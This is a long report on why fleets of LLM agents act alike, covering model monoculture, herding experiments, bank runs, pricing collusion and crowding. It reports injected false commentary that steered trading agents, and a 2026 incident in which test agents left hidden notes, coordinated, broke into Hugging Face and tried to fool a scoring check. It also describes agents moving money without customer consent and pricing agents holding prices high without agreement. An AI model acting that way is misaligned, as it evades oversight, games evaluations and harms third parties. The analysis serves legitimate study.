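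Ross and colleagues tested whether the correlation between two models depended on their average capability and on whether the same company made both, using all 21 pairs of seven models. They measured capability with an exam in one version of the test and with users' votes in another. Capability predicted the correlation in both versions (p = 0.001 or less), but coming from the same company did not (p = 0.28 and 0.39). They conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity.

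That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. The 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. One weak model that trades erratically would have a low correlation with all six others, and could by itself produce much of the trend with capability. The usual significance test assumes the pairs are independent, so it overstates how certain the result is.

The finding on providers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the test used seven. Any seven of those eight include only three pairs from the same company, so only a very large effect would have been noticeable. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 nano, and the most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the test provides little evidence about the largest models.

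The researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so the remainders still include responses to other information. If two models both buy when the price has been rising, or when analysts are favourable, the test counts this as likeness, though it may be reasonable behaviour. Each trade was also an average of five, which removed much of the random variation, so two agents that each decide once would be less alike than the test indicates.

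### Copies of one model, and models from one company

Other studies can compare more pairs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) ran four small models repeatedly on questions about common misconceptions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Hossain and colleagues compared three Gemini models with each other and compared leading models from different companies.

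| Study | Correlation within a group | Correlation between groups | What a group is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | Repeated runs of one model |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | Models of one family |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 | Models from one company |

The tasks differ, so the rows can't be compared exactly, but the pattern makes sense. Copies of one model are much more alike than different models are. Two different models from one company may be no more alike than models from competitors, though results vary. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, and models from the same family were not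 noticeably more alike than models from different families.

Copies of the same model matter most for a fleet, because one owner will often run hundreds of agents on one model and a popular model will serve many owners. Begin and colleagues found that ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from five copies to forty did not make their joint forecasts more accurate.

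Researchers partly understand why copies of a model are so alike. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after one such step, and the correlation between runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Hossain and colleagues tried a different method of preference training on three small models and found that the correlation, measured mostly between different models, fell slightly from 0.17 to 0.15. These results may be compatible, because preference training could make each model more repetitive without making it more like the others. In that case, something else, perhaps the similar text they all learned from, would have to explain why leading models from different companies share errors.

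### What a second provider can and can't remove

Measured correlations can replace the invented figures used earlier for the family, environmental and private parts in the split by Ross and colleagues. Agents of the same family share the family and environmental parts, while agents of different families share only the environmental part. Two correlations, one between agents of the same family and one between agents of different families, are therefore enough to calculate the sizes of all three parts.

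In the figures from Begin and colleagues, agents on different models have a correlation of 0.40, so the part common to all agents makes up 40% of the variance. Copies of one model have a correlation of 0.68, so the part shared only within a model family makes up another 28%. The remaining 32% is private to each agent. In a large fleet divided equally among n families, the average correlation is 0.40 + 0.28/n.

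| Model families in a large fleet | Average correlation | Most independent agents it can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| A different one for every agent | 0.40 | 2.5 |

A second provider removes half of the 28% at once, and each further one brings less.

These numbers come from small models and from questions chosen because they mislead people, which probably inflates the common part. The split also assumes that different model families' quirks are unrelated, and the studies above give reason to doubt that. If GPT and Claude learned the same misconception from the same websites, the calculation counts it as environmental, though nothing in the agents' surroundings caused it. The 40% therefore mixes the effects of similar training and shared inputs. To separate them, a researcher would have to compare copies of one model given different inputs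 with different models given the same inputs.

### Inputs that agents share whatever model they run on

Forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup are an example of shared inputs making agents' decisions alike. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web before each of the 104 matches and forecast the result. All four picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. Their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmakers' odds. In the eight matches where one agent disagreed, the odds were close to even.

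The agents came from four companies, but which company an agent came from made almost no difference to its picks. This is probably because the agents read the same odds, but the test doesn't prove it, since a good forecaster's estimates would be close to the odds even without reading them. Gemini's forecasts stayed close to the odds, though only 12% of them mentioned the odds.

A news feed can have the same effect on trades. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave the same fake headline to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold their whole position. They also point out that developers of trading agents tend to copy a few published designs. Agents built this way would share prompts and consult their sources in the same order, even if their owners use different models.

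Shared tools are easier to overlook. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a trading experiment in which the managing agents came from four model families but all handed their research to sub-agents drawn from the same few models. Of about 35,600 recorded sub-agent steps, 60% ran on GPT-5.5. Someone who checked only the managers would have counted four model families and missed that much of what the managers read had come through one model.

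Risk rules and starting conditions can synchronise agents without affecting their judgement. If every agent must sell after a 5% loss and all bought on the same day, they will reach the limit together, like the simulated traders that began with equal cash.

### What would make agents differ

One simple way to try to make copies of a model decide differently is to give them different personalities. Steven Edwards tested this with stock picking, in a paper that Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* summarises. He wrote 100 investor personas for GPT-4o, including value investors, momentum traders and contrarians, and had each choose fifty American shares. He then made a portfolio of the fifty shares named most often. Of these, 46 were also on the list that GPT-4o gave when asked once with no persona. All fifty shares in the portfolio were large companies in the S&P 500,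 and Edwards thinks the selection mostly reflects how much the media write about them.

The personas' portfolios varied, although people sometimes say of this test that they all chose the same one. Their lists contained 1,059 different shares between them, when identical lists would have contained fifty. The choices varied around one default, and pooling them brought it back, as the correlation floor predicts. If 100 funds bought what these personas recommended, they would buy shares in many different companies, but their purchases would still be concentrated in the same few dozen.

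In experiments by Begin and colleagues, giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, moderately reduced the correlation of their errors, from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy.

Random sampling also makes copies differ. An LLM chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In the same study, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and left accuracy at about 70%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy had dropped to 62%.

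A lower correlation is not always an improvement, because it can come from adding private errors as well as from removing shared ones. If each agent's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.6, the floor is 0.6. Adding independent random noise that doubles the variance to 2 lowers the correlation to 0.3 and raises the maximum effective number of agents from 1.7 to 3.3. But the floor is still 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the group looks twice as diverse and is no more accurate. When 15 small models estimated quantities, repeated answers from one model scattered independently around its usual answer, but the usual answers of different models were wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 once extreme questions counted for less. Adding noise can't remove that shared error.

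User context and memory are more promising, because they can give agents different information or different aims. An agent that manages a pensioner's savings has reason to trade differently from one that works for a 25-year-old, even with the same model and the same news. Agents that remember their past trades will also behave less alike as their histories diverge, unless their memories fill up with the same headlines. Most of the measurements above come from identical prompts without history, so they probably overstate, by an unknown amount, how alike agents with real users would be.

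It is less clear that agents would choose differently from one another when doing so benefits them. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), LLMs with no incentive to agree or disagree made much more similar choices than people did. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, reports that LLMs kept making similar choices even when they were rewarded for being different, whereas people varied theirs. For example, LLM agents that each expect a side street to be full might all switch to the same alternative road.

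Agents with the same beliefs can still act differently. In the World Cup test, the agents made nearly the same forecasts, and each could also bet up to $100 of play money on each match. Claude staked $1,519 over the tournament, while Gemini staked $8,660. Claude bet against the favourite in 58% of its bets, compared with 5% for Grok. The agents' returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%.

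## Do LLM agents herd when they trade or set prices?

In a direct test of herding, LLM agents copied other traders less often than human professionals did. They can still all make the same mistake if they read the same false information. Experiments also suggest that LLM pricing agents can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, because few investment firms let AI trade by itself yet.

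### How many firms let AI trade?

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in a speech on 1 October 2026 that only 5% of asset managers, the firms that invest other people's money, give AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026). She added that the share may rise. The ECB published the speech as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that the figure comes from a 2026 survey, and that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI in some form.

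The 5% counts firms, so it doesn't measure how much money AI controls. It also combines AI that recommends shares to a human manager with AI that places orders, which has much more power. But people can still act on the advice of an AI that has no authority to trade. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on the chatbot enough to affect trading and market outcomes.

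Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the same risks in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (16 November 2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt the market. He also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England had discussed how AI agents could affect markets and payments.

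CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* describes Barr's concern as "herd-like behavior". The traders he describes react to the same news through similar models and need not watch each other, so this is not herding in the strict sense. CNA also reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a risk. Their concerns included cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in those companies' earnings, so the figure is weak evidence about herding.

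### A herding experiment, repeated with language models

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested language models for herding in the strict sense. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009, giving the models instructions that mirrored the originals.

The participants trade one imaginary asset, which starts at a price of 50. If there is news about it, it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. In every round, each trader states whether they would buy, sell or stay out if their signal were good, and if it were bad. The experimenters then pick one trader to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price according to what that trade implies about the asset's value.

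In one version, everybody knows that there is news and that every trader has a signal. If the first trader buys, the market maker infers a good signal and raises the price to 70. If the next trader's signal is bad, the two signals cancel, so the asset is worth 50 to her and she should sell at 70. Unlike the shopkeepers in the earlier example, she gains nothing by copying, because the price already includes what the earlier trade revealed.

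In the other version, there is news only 15% of the time. Otherwise the asset is worth 50 and people trade at random. A trader with a signal knows there is news, but the market maker doesn't, and gives each trade only a 14% chance of coming from someone with a signal. By Hansen and Lee's formulas, two purchases therefore raise the price only to 58. A trader who knows there is news can learn more from those purchases. Even with a bad signal, she should value the asset at 69, so she should ignore her signal and buy. Herding is profitable here because the price lags behind what informed traders can work out.

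| Share of decisions | Professionals, news certain | LLMs, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | LLMs, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
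| Trade against own signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee report cascades in 0% to 9% of the AI decisions, compared with around 20% among professionals. The difference in herding is smaller, because they count a cascade whenever a trader would make the same trade with either signal, even if that trade goes against the crowd. The professionals followed the crowd in this way in only about 5% of decisions when news was certain and 6% when it was uncertain. The models never did, since all their cascades went against the crowd.

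The four models behind these averages also differed widely. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 37% and Amazon's Nova Pro in 38%, both less often than the professionals. These two mostly departed from their signals by not trading, which cannot start a rush to buy or sell but leaves other traders with fewer partners.

In a preliminary version from July 2025, Hansen and Lee used three models and found cascades in at most 5% of decisions. The higher figure of 9% came after they added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have made the same trade with either signal in 18% of its decisions when news was certain. They did not find herding in the main experiment in either version.

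### Why the models did not follow the crowd

The models mostly avoided herding by failing to learn from other traders. Hansen and Lee give an example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and stayed out once, and the price had reached 62. Claude calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, which would be correct if it had seen no trades. It therefore decided to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Taking the earlier trades into account would have raised those values to 96 and 83, so Claude should have bought either way. It expected to make 32 by selling on a bad signal, but would have lost 21 on average.

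To see how common this was, Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify all the models' explanations for their decisions. Neither Claude model ever mentioned the market trend or earlier trades, while Nova Pro did so in 3% of its explanations and Llama 3 in 31%. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but these explanations are consistent with the trades, which hardly ever depended on what others had done.

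This mistake costs the agent money but helps the market, because a trader who always follows her own signal reveals it to everyone else. Banerjee wanted the same effect when he proposed stopping the first few people from seeing each other's choices. But people who run trading agents want them to make money, so Hansen and Lee gave the models extra guidance on making the most profitable decision. They see this guidance as a stand-in for the fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) that a financial firm would probably do before using such a model.

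With this guidance, the models ignored their signals and followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. The average payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency, and the worst loss rose from 11 to 28. Herding was the best choice in 82% of decisions, up from 37%, probably because agents that follow the crowd make the record of trades more one-sided, which gives the next agent more reason to follow. The models still herded in only a little over half of the decisions where it was the best choice, so they herded less than a perfectly rational agent would have.

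The professionals received no such guidance, so the 47% can't be compared fairly with their 6%. But it shows that a better prompt can raise language models' low rate of herding, and a firm would profit from using one. A more capable model might also work out the right answer by itself. All four models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and Hansen and Lee warn that later ones may behave differently.

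Most other changes to the set-up made less difference. The models did not herd at any of the three temperatures that Hansen and Lee tried, or when told to act as a professional trader or an automated adviser. Raising the imaginary reward to a million pounds per unit produced herding in only 0.4% of decisions. Changing the signals' colours from the original white and blue mattered much more. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the meanings were swapped, they did so only 51% of the time. They traded the wrong way on both signals in a quarter of decisions and followed the crowd in about 9%. The models had learned from their training text that red means bad, and a clear instruction did not fully override this association. If many traders' agents share it, a badly designed data feed could mislead all of them at once.

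### Do LLM traders produce bubbles?

A bubble occurs when people pay more for something than it is worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Traders can create a bubble without ignoring their own information, so LLM agents might cause one even though herding is rare.

Hansen and Lee compare two studies that tested this in different ways. Henning and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents divide their money between cash and a risky asset, and told them what dividends and interest to expect. The agents traded close to the asset's true value, and the researchers concluded that AI traders could make bubbles less likely. Muntoni (2025) gave agents past prices and asked them to predict future ones. Their prices were also calmer than those of human traders and closer to the true value, but this result changed with the model's temperature setting and the wording of the instructions.

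The tasks differ in whether agents can calculate what the asset is worth. If an asset pays a dollar every year forever and the interest rate is 5%, it is worth $20 (1 divided by 0.05), and a model that is good at arithmetic has little reason to pay $30. An agent that sees only prices of $20, $22 and $24 may reasonably predict $26. If the other agents predict the same and buy, the price rises and their forecasts come true, which creates a feedback loop. Agents can therefore be good at valuing an asset and still push its price too high when they aren't told what it will pay. Real shares fall between the two experiments, since companies publish their earnings but nobody knows what they will earn in ten years.

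Another paper that Hansen and Lee cite, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025), also studied price forecasts. Its LLM agents were not strictly rational, but their answers varied less than people's. That could be a disadvantage in a market, because traders who disagree about whether a price will rise or fall can trade with each other, but few will want to sell if they all expect it to rise.

### When private information is not private

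Hansen and Lee's agents each acted on their own signals and hardly affected one another. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, agents together pushed the price far from its true value. The two results are compatible because Hansen and Lee measured how agents react to each other's actions, while Ross and colleagues measured how agents react to something they all read.

In Hansen and Lee's design, each private signal is a separate draw. If eight agents each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. On average, between five and six of them trade in the right direction, and the price moves roughly where it should. If all eight instead get their signal from the same news service, each is still right 70% of the time and none copies another, but the chance that all eight are wrong rises to 30%.

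Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information may make markets react in more varied ways. This would be true of agents that have different information. But agents that never copy each other can still make the same trades if their information comes from the same feeds, or if similar models interpret it in the same way. Each market in Hansen and Lee's main experiment contained copies of a single model, and when news was uncertain, three of the four models followed their signal every time. Given the same signal, all copies of any one of these three models would have made the same trade.

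### False commentary, and an instruction to trade on it

Ross and colleagues ran their simulated market for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. In each round, every LLM agent saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a roughly accurate estimate of the true value. The price then moved in proportion to the average purchase or sale per trader.

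LLM agents kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. Models that reacted more strongly to mispricing kept it closer, though this pattern rests on only three models. For every dollar the share was underpriced, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite bought about 1.5 shares, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1.25 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.15. In markets with only one of these models, the average errors were $1.33, $1.69 and $2.10 respectively.

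This improvement came when LLM agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, so it does not show that the agents would do better than people. The agents also received an estimate of the true value, and a one-line program that buys below that estimate and sells above it would pass the same test.

In the control condition, agents received eight ordinary market remarks each round, and every order they placed moved the price in the right direction. When the comments falsely claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the share of such orders in markets made up entirely of LLM agents fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

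Suppose the true value of a share rises to $120 while its price is still $100. Without the comments, an agent sees that the share is $20 too cheap and buys. With the comments, it lowers its estimate to between $84 and $90, decides the share is too expensive, and sells. The other agents have read the same comments, so they make the same mistake.

The comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so an agent may have believed the claim or simply followed the instruction. Sonnet scores higher than Haiku on general tests but traded in the wrong direction more often. Better models may follow instructions more faithfully, which would explain this result, but two models are too few to tell. The agents also had no way to check the claim. They had one estimate of the value and eight unanimous warnings that it was wrong. A person in that position might have sold too, but there was no human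 group for comparison.

When only LLM agents traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. A rough calculation suggests that belief in the comments can't explain all of it. Random traders push the price up as often as down, so given how much the true value changes, their price should differ from it by at least $10 on average. The LLM agents' average error would then be at least $50 to $70. But agents who fully believed the comments would think the right price was 25% to 30% below the true value, an average error of about $26 to $31. They should have started buying once the price fell below that. Either they took "overvalued" as a reason to sell at almost any price, or the reported multiple compares their error with something smaller than the error of random trading.

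An experiment could separate belief from obedience by giving some agents the claim without the instruction and others the instruction without the claim. If the claim alone made them sell, owners would need to check the agents' sources. If only the instruction did, it would be more useful to train agents to ignore orders that arrive in news or comments. In Wang and Saxena's test, the fake headline that made models from three companies sell everything was closer to a claim alone, which suggests that false news can be enough, at least when it is dramatic. Either way, the immediate damage to a fleet is the same, because whoever controls a source that all the agents read can make them all act at once.

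The simulation also leaves out several things that made the real crashes worse. Nobody borrowed money, so losses could not force anyone to sell. The market maker always quoted prices and never widened the gap between its buying and selling prices. The price responded to the average order rather than the total, so a thousand agents each selling one share would move it no more than ten would. In August 2007, the number of funds selling was part of the problem. The experiment therefore shows how a common input can distort a price, but not how far many real sellers would push it.

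### Bank runs by AI agents

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, a trader's profit depends on the price she pays and what the asset turns out to be worth, not on what others do afterwards. By contrast, the last savers to withdraw from a troubled bank may get nothing.

Suppose 100 people each have $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $30,000 in cash and has lent out the other $70,000. The loans are good, but if the bank has to sell them quickly, it gets only 60 cents on the dollar, or $42,000. Everyone's money is safe if nobody panics, but if everyone withdraws at once, the bank can pay only the first 72. A saver who is sure that the loans are good should still withdraw if she expects most of the others to, because their withdrawals will use up the money that would have paid her. This is true even if the others know nothing that she doesn't.

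Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's argument that AI agents could make such runs much faster. Until now, a customer had to order each transfer. An agent could notice signs of trouble, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

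Barr said that large banks had already found agents attempting transactions on people's accounts when the banks couldn't confirm that the customer had agreed. He didn't name the banks or say how many incidents there were, so we can't tell how common this is.

*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reported in October that technical obstacles and customers' inertia would prevent AI agents from moving savings out of banks en masse any time soon. Inertia protects banks because most people don't move their savings whenever another bank offers slightly more. But people use agents partly to do things they can't be bothered to do themselves, so this protection will weaken if such agents become widely used. Deposit insurance also gives insured savers less reason to withdraw their money from a failing bank, although it would not stop agents from moving money to earn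 higher interest.

We can't predict how LLM agents would behave in a bank run from their behaviour in Hansen and Lee's market. An agent that ignores other traders may be slow to join a run. But if thousands of copies act on the same warning sign, such as a fall in the bank's share price, they could all withdraw at the same moment without reacting to each other.

### Can pricing agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

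In the RealPage case, one company recommended rents to many landlords. Pricing agents could weaken competition even if each seller uses its own agent and no one pools data, because each agent can watch its competitors' prices and learn that price cuts lead to retaliation.

The two landlords in the earlier example illustrate this. At a rent of $1,500 each, both earn $90,000 a month. One of them can cut the rent to $1,125 and earn $101,250, a gain of $11,250. If the other responds the next month by competing properly, both then charge $1,000 and earn $80,000 a month, which is $10,000 less than before the cut. By the third month, the first landlord's losses exceed the gain from the cut. An agent that looks only one month ahead will undercut, but one that looks further ahead may keep its rent high if it expects the other to retaliate.

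Lagarde mentioned research in which trading programs learned to collude in a simulated market without communicating. This appears to be the work of Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025). According to Hansen and Lee's earlier version, their programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error what action works best in each situation. Nobody had programmed them to collude, yet they earned more than they would have under competition. They were not language models, so the result does not show that LLM agents do the same.

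In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. In each round, an agent received the firms' earlier prices and its own sales and profits, and it could write notes for later rounds. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion. They still soon settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their written plans suggested that they avoided cutting prices partly to prevent a price war.

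Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on prices. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged more than agents told that lower prices usually increase sales. Both groups charged more than competing firms would be expected to. An owner could therefore write a prompt that unintentionally leads to high prices, and if many sellers copied that prompt from a guide, their agents would all charge high prices.

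This is not herding in the strict sense either, because the agents used their own information to predict what a competitor would do next, rather than setting it aside to copy the competitor. They also did not need a shared vendor to pass on private data, although the competing agents in these experiments ran on the same model. Giving each seller a different model would end the coordination only if some of the models were more likely to cut prices.

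The experiment used a much older model than today's, in a simple market with few sellers. With many sellers, fear of a price war should restrain each one less, because it is harder to tell who cut prices first and retaliation also hurts the sellers who kept their prices up. It is also unclear how such agents would fare against people, or against simple programs that always undercut. If one large seller keeps cutting its price whatever the others do, the agents can't keep prices high by holding back from cuts themselves.

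## Which market mechanisms carry over to AI agents that do other work?

AI agents that write code, buy goods, book services or run computer systems can act alike for most of the reasons that traders do. Common signals and shared vendors matter in any kind of work, because agents may read the same information or run on the same model. Crowding occurs wherever many agents need the same limited service. Forced selling has no close counterpart, since few of these agents work with borrowed money. The best evidence from outside finance comes from July 2026, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. These agents had exchanged messages for days beforehand, which the trading programs of 2007 and 2010 could not do.

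| Mechanism | Market case | Counterpart | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common signal | Funds that ranked shares on the same patterns | Agents that act on the same document or notice | Good: tests of single decisions and one real incident |
| Shared vendor | RealPage's pricing software | Agents of many owners that run on one model | Good for likeness, thin for harm |
| Crowding | Funds that held the same shares | Agents that want the same service at the same time | Moderate: very small experiments and one real overload |
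| Forced exit | Funds that sold to meet limits on debt | Agents that run out of time or budget | Weak: no documented chain |
| Activity read as information | The selling program that followed trading volume | Agents that treat other agents' activity as a sign of success | Moderate: one real incident |
| Simultaneous withdrawal of capacity | Market makers that stopped buying | Servers or agents that stop work on the same warning | Good for ordinary software, none for LLM agents |

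### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of text as proof. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but the agents all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave notes there for others to read.

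The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. The first note on the main message board, posted on the evening of 8 July, was a request for help with a task that had no solution. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

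Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that perhaps nobody could solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data.

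According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' habit of leaving notes began in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a message asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and eventually wrote their own.

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was describing its own failure, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol made mistakes and may have been too charitable. The test also required hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do the same.

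### One document, one model

Suppose a security notice wrongly claims that a common piece of software is unsafe and names a replacement. Thousands of coding agents could read the notice and install the replacement the same night, each without knowing what the others did. The earlier tests give good reason to expect this, because models from different companies sold shares in response to the same fake headline and picked the same football results, and nothing about those reactions is specific to shares or football. Wang and Saxena extend their warnings about trading agents to agents in software, healthcare, law and crypto, though their simulations cover only trading.

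The agents at OpenAI made a shared mistake of this kind. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the proof text for any task without solving it. But a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a further check on whether they had used the specified flaw. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the text for full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected. Some had read the paper and others saw the claim on the board, so the error spread through both a common source and messages between agents.

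Copies of a model can reach the same idea separately. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the message board, about five hours apart. The agent that started the main board also did not know that a different board had appeared about five hours earlier.

A fault that reaches every copy at once, such as a bad model update, is a larger danger than a shared idea. Nagaraj and Lee treat corrupted shared software as this kind of fault, and apply this to fleets that write code or sort patients by urgency. Ordinary software has already had such faults. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Those crashes were easy to see, but if an update made coding agents slightly worse at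 noticing one kind of security flaw, their owners would find out much later, because the agents would still produce code that runs.

An AI vendor could profit when its customers act alike, as RealPage may have done, but this depends on the work its agents do. A company that supplied shopping agents to millions of buyers could direct them all to a seller that paid it to do so, while a supplier of coding agents gains nothing when its customers end up with the same bug.

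### A hundred agents and sixty places

Investors in a crowded trade cannot all exit at once, but for agents doing other kinds of work, the usual problem is that too many try to use the same service. Suppose 100 agents each want to use a service every evening, and it can handle 60. If more than 60 use it, it slows down so much that none of them gets any work done. The agents can't talk to each other, but they all know how many used it on earlier evenings.

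If 100 agents all follow the fixed rule "go to the venue unless it was too busy yesterday", all of them go on the first evening, none on the second and all again on the third. A cleverer rule doesn't help, because agents that apply the same fixed rule to the same record all make the same choice.

Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe. As *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains, if everybody expects the bar to be full, nobody goes and it stays empty, so the shared forecast makes itself false. If the bar has room for exactly half of the customers, the problem is also called the minority game, because the smaller group has made the better choice.

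Choosing at random solves most of the problem. If each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to come, 50 come on average, and more than 60 come only about 2% of the time, but this leaves ten places empty on a typical evening. If each agent instead comes with probability 0.6, average attendance equals the capacity of 60, but more than 60 come on 46% of evenings. On those evenings the excess averages only about four agents, so the better choice depends on how much harm a small overload does.

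The agents can be exact copies of each other, as long as each tosses its own coin to decide. Their similarity does harm when it makes their choices correlated. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' choices, the typical deviation of attendance from 50 rises from 5 agents to 16.5. Each agent still comes half the time, but more than 60 come on roughly a quarter of evenings.

Agents can do better still by combining chance with memory. If 10,000 agents toss coins, they typically miss an even split by about 50. With a hundred times as many agents, the miss is ten times as large. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) describes a rule that uses past attendance to set the odds. Under this rule, the average shortfall from the best possible result can grow more slowly than any fixed power of the number of agents. A single agent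 can't expect to gain by breaking the rule, so owners would have little reason to cheat. This is a mathematical result about agents that follow the rule, and LLM agents may not find the rule by themselves.

### What LLM agents do when places are short

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. The agents could not communicate. They knew how many agents and places there were, and usually saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds. An agent won a point if it went when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

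With four agents and two places, large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caused an overload in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies caused one in 53.8%, and agents choosing by coin toss would cause one in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make collective failure more likely. They also admit that the comparison is confounded, because the runs differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness. Some of the models, such as GPT-3.5, were years old.

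Coin-tossing is also an odd baseline for agents told to win points. If the other three agents toss coins, going wins half the time and staying away wins only one time in eight, so an agent does better by going more often. If all four agents use the same odds, none can gain by changing its own once each goes about 65% of the time. Too many then come in 57% of rounds. The small models therefore did about as badly as self-interested players would be expected to, and only the large ones did worse. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the same conflict in the original bar problem, where each customer chooses sensibly but together they spoil the evening for everyone.

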